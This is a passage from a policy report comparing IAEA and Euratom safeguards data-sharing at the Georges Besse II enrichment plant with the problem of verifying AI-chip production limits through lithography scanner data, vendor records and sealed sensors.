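Sharing is also easier if different instruments deliver data in the same way. The IAEA began remote monitoring in 1997 and built up a large and varied network of instruments. In 2012 it began to define common requirements, known as RAINSTORM (Real-time And INtegrated STream-Oriented Remote Monitoring). According to *Evolution of RAINSTORM* (2014), the requirements published in 2013 cover the data interface and data security of all new safeguards instruments capable of remote monitoring. The interface uses HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to request pages. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) lists the online enrichment monitor, a surveillance camera system, a set of remotely monitored seals and a laser scanner for checking containers among the compliant instruments.

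Euratom's system is RADAR (Remote Acquisition of Data and Review). Swinhoe, Schwalbach and colleagues explain that it combines standard commercial hardware and software with customised modules, from which Euratom staff assemble a system for each plant. A companion package, CRISP, helps inspectors review the data.

Euratom shares most of its research results with the IAEA or offers them to it, according to Schwalbach, Schoop and colleagues (2015). Shared technology can let the two organisations install one instrument instead of two, but joint-use agreements still have to settle who may open it, repair it or see its data first.

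### The case for and against joint use

In 2009, Tolk and Zendel set out the arguments for sharing. It can give the IAEA data it could not obtain with strictly independent equipment. It can also save money, make safeguards less of a burden for operators and reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. At large automated plants, they saw sharing as the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its goals for efficiency and effectiveness.

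The objections to joint use are about as weighty as the arguments for it. Others may doubt that the IAEA's conclusions are independent. An operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs, or sees its readings, has a better chance of defeating it. The savings may also disappear, because the authentication that joint use requires can cost more than a separate instrument.

Partners in these arrangements often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that trusting partners in this way would in many cases let them alter the equipment or the data, so they must be considered potential adversaries unless the IAEA's director general directs otherwise.

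The rules for joint use follow from this:

- The deputy director general for safeguards must approve each arrangement.
- Specialists must carry out a second vulnerability analysis that covers the shared use.
- The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the other party cannot get at it unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- The agreement should specify who calibrates and maintains the equipment, and how.
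- The operator does not see a measurement before making its declaration, and may never see some of the data.

The rules about access are probably the most inconvenient for an operator. If a shared scale breaks down on a Friday evening, the operator's engineers may have to wait for an inspector before they can open it. An operator that needs the scale for production therefore has a good reason to want its own.

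Operators must make their declarations before seeing the IAEA's measurements because every measurement contains some error. Suppose a product cylinder weighs 2,200 kilograms and the IAEA's scale reads 2,197. An operator who saw the reading first could declare 2,197 and later remove three kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, and the declaration would still match the measurement.

An operator who knew the true cylinder weights could hide material by declaring the IAEA's figure whenever it was too low. Garner and Whitaker's reference plant fills 720 product cylinders a year, and they expect an error of about 1.8 kilograms each time the load cells weigh one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the operator could hide an average of about 0.7 kilograms per cylinder, or 517 kilograms a year. At 3 percent enrichment, that contains about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, well below the 75 kilograms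 in a significant quantity. The plant's annual balance probably wouldn't reveal the loss, because 517 kilograms is close to the balance's ordinary random error. Inspectors might notice that the declarations never exceeded their own readings.

An operator can learn an instrument's measurements even if inspectors withhold their report. Tolk and Zendel treat any unencrypted data outside a tamper-indicating enclosure as already shared with the operator. They also warn about sensors that trigger other equipment. If a motion detector switches on a camera, an adversary who can observe the signal may learn how much movement the detector ignores, so the IAEA has to disguise the signal.

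If shared equipment does not meet all the requirements, the parties can agree on extra measures to compensate. The IAEA may also check whether data from an operator's untrusted equipment are consistent with other evidence.

The risk that joint use poses to an operator's secrets depends on the process. Finch and colleagues suggest starting with plants that will seal spent reactor fuel in canisters for permanent burial. Cranes there could weigh each fuel assembly as they moved it, which would help inspectors track the fuel before burial, after which nobody could check it again. The operator is unlikely to regard these weights and movements as sensitive. Enrichment plants are a harder case because frequent weight readings can reveal how the centrifuges perform.

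### From Georges Besse II's load cells to the inspectors

Georges Besse II in France is a working example of shared operator data at an enrichment plant. Orano, the French authorities, Euratom and the IAEA began to develop the system in 2008. The IAEA and Euratom share the servers and the software, but the measurements come from equipment that Orano uses to run the plant. As Vial and colleagues describe it, the weighing data travel as follows:

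1. Load cells at each feed, product and tails station produce an analogue signal, and a local weight controller converts it into digital form.
2. Programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that help run the plant, collect the weights from the local controllers.
3. The weights pass through a data concentrator and a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.
4. Euratom's servers store the weights, which become available every ten minutes. Each of the two enrichment installations, North and South, has its own servers, with backups.
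5. Inspectors analyse the stored data with a program called Inspector Studio.

The servers also receive data from accountancy scales and mass spectrometers. The scales weigh every cylinder that enters or leaves the enrichment process. The spectrometers measure the isotopes in the gas, at intervals that depend on whether it is feed, product or tails.

Orano needs the diode more than the inspectorates do. The plant is highly automated, and malicious software spreading from Euratom's computers to the controllers could damage it or make it unsafe. The diode prevents this by letting data travel only from the plant to the inspectors. It does not check whether the data are correct, so a false weight can still reach the inspectors.

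Euratom keeps its computers in dedicated rooms, isolated from outside networks. Each update to the operating system or an application is first checked for malware on a terminal that Orano maintains. This is sensible security for a plant that could be a target for cyberattacks, but it is quite different from Tolk and Zendel's rule that the IAEA approves and installs all patches. If the terminal broke down, or Orano chose to delay, the inspectorates might have to wait for a security fix.

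### Why the inspectors do not tap the load cells

The participants considered splitting the analogue signals from the load cells, which would have given the inspectorates weights that had not passed through Orano's controllers. They judged this unrealistic and decided to collect the data from the programmable logic controllers instead.

Secrecy was a major reason for not using a direct connection. Such a connection would have broken the agreed limit on how often the inspectorates receive weights, because its continuous analogue signal would have shown them everything that happened between readings.

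Ten minutes is still far shorter than the two or three hours that Garner and Whitaker recommended, so the limit matters little for the annual balance. Having to rely on Orano's controllers for the weights is a greater drawback for the inspectors.

Collecting data close to the sensors had required considerable effort and expense on cybersecurity. With hindsight, Vial and colleagues suggest that other plants could share data from further along the chain, using the central system that supervises production, as long as the data entered the inspectorates' custody continuously and in real time. This would probably be cheaper, but it would add another operator-run system in which someone could change the data before the inspectorates received them. They acknowledge that extra measures, including the presence of inspectors, might be necessary to authenticate the data.

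### Custody without ownership

Custody is control over stored data that prevents any other party from altering or deleting them. It does not depend on who owns the instrument. Orano owns the load cells at Georges Besse II, but the inspectorates have custody of the weight readings once these reach Euratom's servers. Owning the storage is not enough either. If Euratom bought a server but Orano had the administrator's password, Euratom would not have custody of the data on it, because Orano could alter or delete them.

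Suppose Orano secretly connected a feed cylinder at 10 a.m. and heard at 2 p.m. that inspectors had arrived. The cylinder's weights would already be on the server, and Orano could not delete them. To hide the cylinder, it would have had to falsify the weights as the cylinder emptied and keep them consistent with the product, the tails and the accountancy scales, without knowing when inspectors would come.

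Custody therefore protects well against an operator who changes the records after the event, but much less well against one who prepares the deception in advance, because it begins only when the inspectorate receives the data. An inspectorate for AI chips could in principle take custody of data from scanners it did not own, but it would have the same problem with anything that happened to the data before they arrived.

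### What Inspector Studio calculates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed Inspector Studio for both inspectorates. The software plots each cylinder's weight as it fills or empties, follows cylinders through the process area and calculates balances of uranium and uranium-235. It also compares the load cells with the accountancy scales. *Development and Functionalities of a Software Tool to Perform the Monitoring* (Richir, Lebrun and colleagues, 2017) adds that the program identifies cylinders automatically and calculates a mass for each, which inspectors can compare with the operator's declaration.

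A single weighing cannot show that a cylinder contains uranium hexafluoride, because something else could weigh the same. Filling curves give inspectors much better evidence of the contents if the data show that the cylinder filled at a normal rate at a product station while the feed cylinders emptied to match.

Inspector Studio can also calculate the enrichment of a cylinder's contents without a measurement of that cylinder. If the masses balance, it calculates the product's enrichment from the enrichment reported for the tails, or the other way round. The result for the product is sensitive to errors in the reported tails enrichment. In the earlier example, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium yields about 108 kilograms of product at 4.5 percent and 892 kilograms of tails at 0.25 percent. If the tails were reported as 0.30 percent instead, the product would appear to be only 4.1 percent enriched.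 The error grows about eightfold because there is about eight times as much tails as product.

The masses do limit the product in this example to 6.6 percent enrichment, even if the tails contained no uranium-235, provided that the feed was natural uranium and the weights were right. Weights alone could therefore rule out highly enriched uranium in those product cylinders, but they could not confirm that the product was at 4.5 percent rather than 5. To confirm that, inspectors need a trustworthy measurement of at least one of the streams.

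As of 2021, Inspector Studio covered only the North and South installations. Euratom also collected data from the plant's blending unit, but the program did not analyse them.

### Why inspectors still visit and take samples

The data come from Orano's load cells, controllers, accountancy scales and mass spectrometers. Comparing their readings can expose a faulty sensor or careless falsification, but an operator who controls all the instruments could make the readings agree. The rule that operators must make their declarations before seeing a measurement can't help either, because Orano has the readings before the inspectorates do. Inspectors therefore need some evidence that Orano cannot see or adjust in advance.

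Inspectors can check some of the data during unannounced visits. They see which feed stations are occupied and can compare this with the data on the server, which are wrong if they show a station as vacant when it holds a cylinder. They take gas samples from the header pipes for laboratory analysis, which measures enrichment independently of Orano's spectrometers. They also check the cascade halls for pipework that would let uranium bypass the monitored stations.

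Random visits are better at catching long deceptions than short ones. Suppose an operator falsified data on one day in ten and inspectors made ten visits a year on random days. The chance that at least one visit fell on a day with false data would be about 65 percent. If the operator falsified data on half of all days, the chance would be 99.9 percent. (The number of visits is hypothetical, and inspectors would still have to notice the falsification once they were there.)

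The IAEA has also kept its annual check of the plant's inventory. Inspectors visit before the check to review the flow data and again afterwards for follow-up work. They continue to count cylinders, check their tags, weigh some of them and take samples. They also make a few radiation measurements to check the quality of the collected data, and the number of these measurements no longer rises with the plant's throughput.

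### What the new approach achieved

When the system replaced the IAEA's monthly inspections in November 2020, Orano no longer had to hold new cylinders for inspectors, or disconnect cylinders from the process for the annual inventory check. Inspectors can use the data to verify the weight and calculated enrichment of every product and tails cylinder, rather than a random sample as before. The system also helped during the Covid pandemic, when inspectors could not travel freely but could later retrieve the data for the periods they had missed.

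Vial and colleagues do not give the numbers behind the 60 percent fall in the IAEA's inspection effort. Euratom's effort did not change, so if the two inspectorates had previously spent equal time at the plant, the combined reduction would be 30 percent. That estimate still leaves out the work of building the system over more than a decade and keeping it secure.

The IAEA might save less at a plant outside the EU with no regional inspectorate comparable to Euratom. It would have to maintain the servers and make all the physical checks itself, or rely on the state it was inspecting.

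The 2021 account, written by participants, calls the system reliable but gives no figures for outages, missing data or false alarms, and describes no test in which someone tried to feed the system false weights. No later public evaluation appears to exist, so it is hard to tell whether the savings have lasted.

Georges Besse II was also a favourable place to try the idea. France has nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards voluntarily, so it has little reason to deceive the IAEA about this plant. The experience is good evidence that an operator and two inspectorates can share data from a large commercial plant without disrupting it. It is much weaker evidence that the system would withstand a determined state adversary, which the IAEA assumes when designing its own equipment.

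## Scanner data produced by vendors and chip makers

At Georges Besse II, the inspectorates get their weights from the operator's equipment, but they know what a weight means and can check it on another scale. Scanner data would be harder to interpret and check. The vendor designed the machine's sensors and wrote the software that records their readings, while the chip maker decides what the machine prints. An inspectorate for AI chips would probably need data from both companies to work out what a scanner had been doing, but no agreement in force obliges either to provide any.

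### What the machine and the factory record

ASML (2026) reports that its systems generate terabytes of data. The company uses artificial intelligence to search error logs and service records for the causes of faults. In early pilots, this software identified certain errors more than 70 percent faster while matching engineers' accuracy. Vendors and chip makers collect such data because a stopped scanner is expensive. Neither has needed the data to prove to an outsider what a machine printed.

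A scanner also relies on other records to work. To expose a wafer, it needs a recipe, a set of instructions that specifies which mask to use, where on the wafer to print and how much light energy to apply per unit of area (the dose). The scanner prints one rectangular area, or field, at a time and repeats the pattern across the wafer, so its software has to keep track of the exposures. The software also has to identify the mask, because printing with the wrong one would ruin the wafer.

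A scanner must handle all this information while it works, but there is little public evidence on how long it keeps the information or whether any of it leaves the factory.

The chip maker also has its own production records. Factories move wafers in batches called lots, and a central computer system tracks each lot from one machine to the next. These records should show which product a wafer will become, which steps it has been through and whether anyone scrapped it, while a scanner's log covers only the steps on that scanner.

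The table shows who probably controls each kind of data. ASML's account confirms only that error logs and service records exist and that the company analyses them. The rest is inferred from how scanners and factories work, and contracts may well differ between customers.

| Data | Who generates them | Who could alter them | Who receives them | What the chip maker might withhold from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
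| Event and error logs | The scanner, running the vendor's software | The vendor through software, the chip maker through physical access | The chip maker, and the vendor for diagnosis | Entries that reveal a product or process |
| Exposure counts and dose | The scanner | The same two companies | The chip maker, and perhaps the vendor | Totals for each product, and dose settings |
| Recipes and mask identifiers | The chip maker | The chip maker | The scanner and the factory's computers | Most of them, except where a repair requires them |
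| Service records | Whoever did the work | Whoever keeps the record | The vendor for its own work, and usually the chip maker | Repairs done without the vendor |
| Production records | The factory's computers | The chip maker | The chip maker | Probably all of them |

Chip makers have good reason to keep recipes from ASML, which also supplies their competitors. A recipe can reflect years of work on a process. Many factories print chips that other companies designed, so they may not have the right to share some of the details.

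Even if the inspectorate received a mask identifier, it would still need the chip maker to reveal which chip the mask belongs to. Without that, a log showing that a scanner used mask A-1047 on 500 wafers would establish only that the machine printed the same pattern on all 500, and only if nobody had put the label on a different mask.

ASML may also see design information through the software it sells for optical proximity correction, which alters the pattern on a mask to compensate for distortions in printing. In January 2026, ASML completed early validation of a generative AI version with a customer. Selling such software does not by itself give ASML access to the designs, because a customer could run it on its own computers.

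If the vendor and the chip maker each kept a copy of the same log, comparing the two would reveal later edits by the chip maker to its own copy. But the comparison would catch only changes made after the copies separate. As with a split signal from a load cell, a false entry that originated inside the machine would appear in both.

### Why EUV and DUV machines need separate treatment

ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, so its records could in principle cover every one in use. There are few enough machines for an inspectorate to follow each one. ASML says that none is in China.

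DUV machines are much more numerous, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make them too. Even the number of ASML's own machines in China is hard to determine from public sources. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in the country's fabs. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* quotes a much higher figure of about 1,400 from ASML's China manager, Shen Bo. His figure includes metrology machines, which measure wafers but don't print on them, and probably many older scanners.

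Neither figure gives the number of scanners in China that could make AI chips. To count them, an inspectorate would need a list of machines by model and serial number. The list would matter because, as IO+ notes, Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on multi-patterning with DUV machines.

ASML's reported claims about constant contact with its machines concern EUV scanners. They may not hold for a DUV scanner that a Chinese factory bought years ago.

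### The June 2026 dispute

The dispute over a suspected EUV machine in China is the best public example of someone using vendor data to answer an accusation. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had raised the suspicion with ASML's senior managers in a series of meetings. Centrum.cz's *USA obvinily nejcennější firmu Evropy, že propašovala zakázaný stroj do Číny* dates his warning to April. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reports that the company told Reuters on June 19 that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

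ASML also prepared an internal presentation, which Bloomberg obtained and Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* summarises. It reportedly made three points:

- There were 314 EUV systems in operation worldwide and 26 that had been retired, with none in China.
- EUV scanners communicate continuously with ASML, so the company can detect interruptions, abnormal activity and connection problems.
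- Customers cannot dismantle, transport and reinstall an EUV scanner without ASML's direct help.

The company's denial is on the record, but its presentation is known only from press accounts, which differ slightly even on the title. Tom's Hardware gives the wording as "No indication" of an EUV system in China, while Centrum.cz gives it as "No signature".

American officials have made even less evidence public. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reports that senior officials, speaking anonymously, claimed to have indications that ASML was not acting in good faith. They cited exports of EUV-related equipment, which Tom's Hardware says included systems for transporting EUV machines. They refused to show Bloomberg their evidence because it was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about whether it had proof.

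In The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, people briefed on the allegation call it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts told the magazine that a complete machine was highly unlikely to have reached China. Some thought related components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected the real issue was ASML's trade in older DUV machines.

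ASML's statement leaves some of these possibilities open. It covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it could be true even if a supplier had sold parts to a Chinese buyer. It also covers only equipment "specially designed" for EUV, not general-purpose parts that a builder of EUV machines might still need. The claim that all EUV machines are accounted for is broader, but it covers only complete machines.

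The Dutch government did not act on the allegation. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, called the country's export checks extremely robust, according to ANP's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie*. On July 2 he told The Economist that there was no current investigation. ASML had repeatedly asked Washington for evidence and received none. Neither side appears to have published anything further by the autumn.

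### What the machine count can establish

The Economist describes the 340 machines as all those that ASML has produced. But the 314 in operation and the 26 retired add up to 340, which leaves none in storage, in transit or awaiting installation. That would be surprising for a company that is still delivering machines. The one EUV machine that the Chinese chip maker SMIC bought doesn't fit easily into either group, since it never left the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware. The total may therefore cover only machines that customers have put into service, in which case an inspectorate would also have to ask about the others.

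Inspectors could check such a list by visiting the machines. A small random sample would work badly, because even one EUV machine in the wrong place would matter. If one of the 314 operating machines were not where ASML claimed, ten random visits would have about a 3 percent chance of finding this out. For a 90 percent chance, inspectors would have to visit 283. That would still be much less work than checking the same share of thousands of uranium cylinders, and a 180-tonne machine is unlikely to move between visits.

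Visits would still test only the machines on the list. To know that the list was complete, the inspectorate would need production records from ASML's factory, and perhaps from the suppliers of parts that every machine needs.

### The argument for relying on the vendor

ASML was rebutting an accusation, not proposing a way to verify an agreement. But its points suggest an argument that an inspectorate could rely on vendor data without installing instruments of its own:

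1. Every relevant machine reports to its vendor.
2. No machine can run for long without the vendor.
3. The vendor would notice if someone tampered with a machine or its data.
4. The vendor would report what it knew truthfully.

Some of these premises can compensate for the failure of others. If a machine stopped reporting, for example, its owner might still have to call the vendor when it broke down. But nothing compensates for a dishonest vendor, because the inspectorate would learn about both the missing reports and the breakdown from that vendor.

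### Machines that do not report

Another source, besides the presentation, is an interview with ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, reported in *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*. He said that the company tracks every machine it has shipped, and that each is either in use with a monitored customer or has been dismantled and returned. Fouquet said this about six weeks before the accusation became public, so he was at least not responding to the news reports.

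The 26 retired machines presumably send no data, so ASML's knowledge of them must come from records of dismantling and return. Even excellent records are a different kind of evidence from a live connection, and an inspectorate would want to see the machines or proof of their destruction.

"Continuously" is also ambiguous. A scanner might send a status message every few seconds, or it might upload its logs once a day over an always-open connection. The press accounts don't specify which, or whether the chip maker can filter the messages first. A status message could show that a machine was switched on without showing how many wafers it had processed.

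ASML's data would not include a machine from another vendor. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers in China had built a prototype EUV machine that was being tested in a Shenzhen laboratory. According to The Economist, it had not yet produced working chips, and most industry experts thought a fully functional machine could be a decade away. ASML's data probably cover every EUV machine that can now print chips in quantity, but the parties to a long-lasting agreement could not assume this would remain true.

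### How long a machine could run alone

There is a strong case that EUV machines depend on ASML's parts and service. A complete machine has about 100,000 components and takes several aircraft to ship, so a customer probably could not reassemble one in secret and keep it accurate for years.

An inspectorate would also care about much shorter periods, because a scanner that could run for only a month without its vendor could still cause a serious breach of a production limit. A hypothetical scanner that exposes an average of 100 wafers an hour would make 72,000 wafer passes in 30 days, where one pass means exposing one wafer to one pattern. If each finished wafer needed 20 EUV passes, the scanner could process 3,600 wafers. With about 60 very large AI chips on each wafer, the factory could make as many as 216,000 chips, including defective ones.

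A chip maker could extend this period by stockpiling parts. Unusually large orders might alert the vendor, which is one reason service and sales records could be useful evidence even if nobody trusted the scanner's own log.

The premise is much more doubtful for DUV machines. US lawmakers have proposed the MATCH Act, which would, among other things, end ASML's servicing of machines in China. Critics quoted by IO+ warn that Chinese chip makers could respond by dismantling, modifying and copying their scanners. If they are right, DUV machines could probably run for a long time without ASML. Supporters of the bill assume that losing ASML's service would hurt Chinese production. There is too little public evidence to show how long a DUV scanner would keep working with parts and technicians from elsewhere.

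Parts already reach buyers that a government might want to exclude. In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur found that ASML had sold a component to a Chinese military research institute the year before. Omroep Brabant's *ASML leverde product aan militair onderzoeksinstituut in China* describes it as a part for adjusting a chip machine. ASML replied that the items on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic products that needed no licence. The sale was apparently legal, but it suggests that a list of complete machines would miss a large part of the trade.

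### Whether the vendor would notice tampering

A vendor that monitors its machines closely, as ASML does, knows how a scanner normally behaves and can compare hundreds of them, which no inspectorate could easily do. If a machine in Taiwan suddenly lost its connection, or its temperature readings no longer matched its workload, ASML's engineers would be well placed to see that something was wrong.

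But they are used to find faults, not deliberate deception. The 70 percent improvement in ASML's pilots concerned certain genuine subsystem errors. An adversary could replay ordinary data from an earlier week, which would look healthy. The adversary that Tolk and Zendel assume might manage this unless each machine signed its data with a protected key. ASML's article on its AI work does not discuss signatures, and none of the press accounts of the dispute describes a test in which someone tried to deceive the company.

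Innocent interruptions would also make tampering harder to spot. If each of the 314 operating machines lost its connection once a month, ASML would see about ten interruptions a day and would treat most of them as technical problems. An inspectorate would want to know how long each one lasted and whether anyone had visited the machine afterwards, but sending someone to check every time would be expensive and would annoy customers who had done nothing wrong.

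### Reports of remote disabling

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could shut down EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that the company had reassured Dutch officials about this ability, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks. The report applied only to EUV machines. ASML and its largest EUV customer, TSMC, declined to comment. Taipei Times (2024), the South China Morning Post and insideHPC (2024) repeated Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

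If the report is right, ASML's connection to these machines can carry commands as well as data, unlike the one-way data link at Georges Besse II. This would support the claim that the company has unusually deep access. A vendor that can send commands to a machine may also be able to change its software, and therefore the records the machine produces.

A chip maker or its government might see such a connection as a threat, because a foreign company could use it to stop production. They would then have a reason to cut it other than hiding chips. A shutdown command could not reach a disconnected scanner. The scanner might be designed to stop by itself after losing contact, but the published reports do not describe such a feature.

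### Whether the vendor would report truthfully

ASML would take a large risk by lying to a government or an inspectorate. US authorities fined the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials in 2026 for illegal exports to China, as Centrum.cz notes. ASML's share price fell after the June accusation alone. Concealment would also require many employees to keep quiet, and Nieuwsuur based its investigation on confidential ASML information that had leaked.

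However, DUV-related exports to China made up about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to The Economist. China's share has since fallen, and ASML's finance chief expects the country to account for about 20 percent of systems revenue in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*. The MATCH Act could endanger up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+. Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China* reports that Fouquet has publicly argued that excessive restrictions push China to develop its own technology. He may be right, but ASML would benefit if governments agreed with him.

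ASML's denial in June may have been true, but the company would have wanted to deny the accusation either way. Suppose an observer thought there was a 5 percent chance that an EUV machine was in China, and that ASML was certain to deny the accusation if it was false and 95 percent likely to deny it if it was true. The denial should then lower the observer's estimate only to about 4.8 percent. A list of 340 serial numbers and addresses would be much more persuasive, because someone could check it and expose a false entry.

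Governments could also influence a vendor's reports. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *US pushed ASML to block Chinese sales before deadline* reports that ASML cancelled some DUV shipments to China at the Biden administration's request, although it still had licences for them. If the account is accurate, a government that does not regulate ASML directly changed the company's conduct without a new law.

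The pressure has grown since then. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act is attached to the US defence budget, with a vote expected in mid-December, and that Sjoerdsma insists the Netherlands will not let others dictate its laws. China now has rules that let it penalise foreign companies for complying with American sanctions or export controls. One government might therefore punish a vendor for providing data on a Chinese factory, while another might punish it for withholding them.

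Customer confidentiality is a more ordinary obstacle. When Nieuwsuur asked about its Chinese buyers, ASML declined to discuss individual customers. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* adds that the company believes that suppliers cannot judge whether a Chinese chip maker should be under export controls, and that governments are responsible for national security. This position is reasonable for a supplier, and it suggests that ASML might hand over specified data if the law required it but would be reluctant to decide for itself what looked suspicious.

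### The disputed "eyes and ears" offer

In 2025 two former Bloomberg journalists, Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc, published a Dutch book about ASML, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*. Morales writes in *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US* that the book alleges ASML offered to give Washington information about its Chinese customers, after selling more DUV machines to China than the two governments had informally agreed.

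3DTested gives more detail on the alleged proposal. The United States wanted ASML to stop servicing machines in China, and Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, supposedly suggested that service could continue while the company's engineers reported on developments in the factories. The book attributes the phrase that ASML could be "Washington's eyes and ears in China" to a senior US official, not to ASML.

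ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) rejects the story, calling any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading". It also denies that the company would or did knowingly break an agreement with any government. Baazil and Koc rely on an unnamed official, and ASML has an obvious interest in denying the claim, so outsiders cannot tell from public information whether it is true.

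The allegation could affect verification even if it is false. If a Chinese chip maker believed it, the company would have reason to keep ASML's engineers away from sensitive areas and limit the data its scanners sent out. An inspectorate that later asked for the same data might find that the factory had already stopped sending it. Openly agreed rules on what the vendor could report, and to whom, might reduce the chip maker's suspicion, but it would still have to trust that nothing else was being sent over the same connection.

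### Where a machine is and what it makes

Vendor data are most convincing about a machine's location, which was the subject of the June dispute. A scanner is huge and rarely moves, its vendor installed it, and engineers visit it regularly. ASML's records could give an inspectorate a good starting list of EUV machines to check on site.

A limit on AI chips would also require evidence about output, and Nieuwsuur's investigation shows that sales data provide little of it. The programme identified several of ASML's customers but could not determine which products their chips ended up in. It also could not establish the type of one DUV machine delivered to a quantum research institute in Shenzhen in February 2024.

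An exposure count would help the inspectorate estimate a scanner's output, but the range of possible outputs would still be wide. The hypothetical scanner's 72,000 passes in a month would be enough for 3,600 wafers at 20 passes each, or 7,200 wafers at 10. Each wafer might carry about 60 very large AI chips or several hundred phone chips. The machine's location and the total number of passes in its log would be the same in every case.

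The chip maker's production records should identify the product and the number of passes it needs, so the inspectorate could compare them with the vendor's scanner data. If the factory declared 3,600 wafers with 20 passes each, but the scanner's log showed 90,000 passes, the 18,000 extra passes would be enough for another 900 wafers. Some of the excess might have an innocent explanation, because chip makers can strip the photoresist from a badly printed wafer and expose it again.

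This comparison resembles a uranium balance, but the chip maker can adjust it much more easily. The company could claim that each wafer needed 25 passes instead of 20, so that the declared 3,600 wafers accounted for all 90,000 passes. The inspectorate would have to understand the chip maker's process well enough to know whether the extra five passes were real.

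## What monitoring a scanner would require

To test a chip maker's claim that each wafer needs 25 passes instead of 20, an inspectorate would want a record of the scanner's work that the chip maker could not alter. Since 2023, researchers have published several proposals for monitoring chip factories under an AI agreement. They have written a good deal about sending inspectors to the factories, but very little about how to get trustworthy data from the machines inside. Enrichment practice suggests three possible designs, though all three rest on analogy because nobody appears to have tried any of them on a scanner.

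### What AI agreement proposals say about fabs

The oldest proposal is also the closest to an enrichment-style instrument. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers a fab that declares all its chip-making machines but under-reports how many chips they make. One remedy would be "in-line instrumentation" on the machines or their power systems. Baker would also look for undeclared purchases of materials and monitor the fab's gates for undeclared shipments. Baker does not say what the instruments would measure, who would own them or how anyone would authenticate their data, but judges that they could form part of a layer of checks with at least a 90 percent chance of detecting each attempted violation. That seems optimistic for an unspecified instrument, although Baker offers the scheme as an illustration of what is possible, not as a policy.

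Later proposals rely more on people. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on its output. Inspectors could also check a sample of partly made chips for features the agreement required. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add cameras, inventory audits, interviews with employees and the tracking of EUV machines. They think inspectors could start monitoring fabs within a year, but leave the details of tracking production to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to check that a fab keeps to a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. None of the three fab proposals explains how an inspectorate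 would authenticate production data.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. The treaty's council could cap annual production, and the commentary lists EUV machines among the first things to monitor. Production would stop at any facility where monitoring was not feasible. But the draft leaves the monitoring methods, including any rules on authentication, to an unwritten annex.

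Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also rely on halting any fab that inspectors cannot track. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. They consider tracking feasible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise argues that keeping the supply chain concentrated would leave fewer facilities to monitor. Having fewer facilities makes it easier to send inspectors to all of them, but it does not help inspectors judge whether a scanner's log is true. Until someone defines adequate monitoring, the parties could also disagree about which fabs have to stop.

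*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls fab monitoring and equipment restrictions "currently deployable". That is plausible for inspectors, cameras and export controls, but not for authenticated scanner data.

Researchers have worked out much more about monitoring AI data centres than about monitoring scanners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that rival states would vet together, sensors for quantities such as power use, and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. It lists all of these as things engineers still need to develop. Similar devices for scanners are further off, since there appears to be no published design to start from.

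### A sealed sensor on the scanner

Baker's in-line instrument could be a sensor that the inspectorate owns and keeps in a tamper-indicating enclosure, with its own clock, message counter and private key. It might count wafers, or measure the light source's activity or the machine's power use.

Counting wafers looks like the most promising method. A wafer has to leave the scanner after each pattern, so an optical sensor where wafers enter and exit would count every pass, even if the scanner's own log was wrong. Wafers usually travel to and from a neighbouring machine that coats and develops them, so the sensor might fit where the two machines connect.

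Light-source activity is harder to interpret. At 200 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 18 seconds. An EUV laser firing 50,000 times a second could produce up to 900,000 pulses in that time. A recipe with twice the dose could need about twice as many pulses, so the inspectorate would have to know the dose to convert a pulse count into a wafer count. The chip maker sets the dose, just as an enrichment plant's operator may supply the pressure reading that an enrichment monitor needs.

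A power meter could clamp around the supply cable without touching the scanner. It would show roughly when the scanner was working but not how many wafers it printed, because a scanner also draws power while idle or under test. *Technical Requirements* proposes electricity monitoring for the much easier job of confirming that a fab has shut down.

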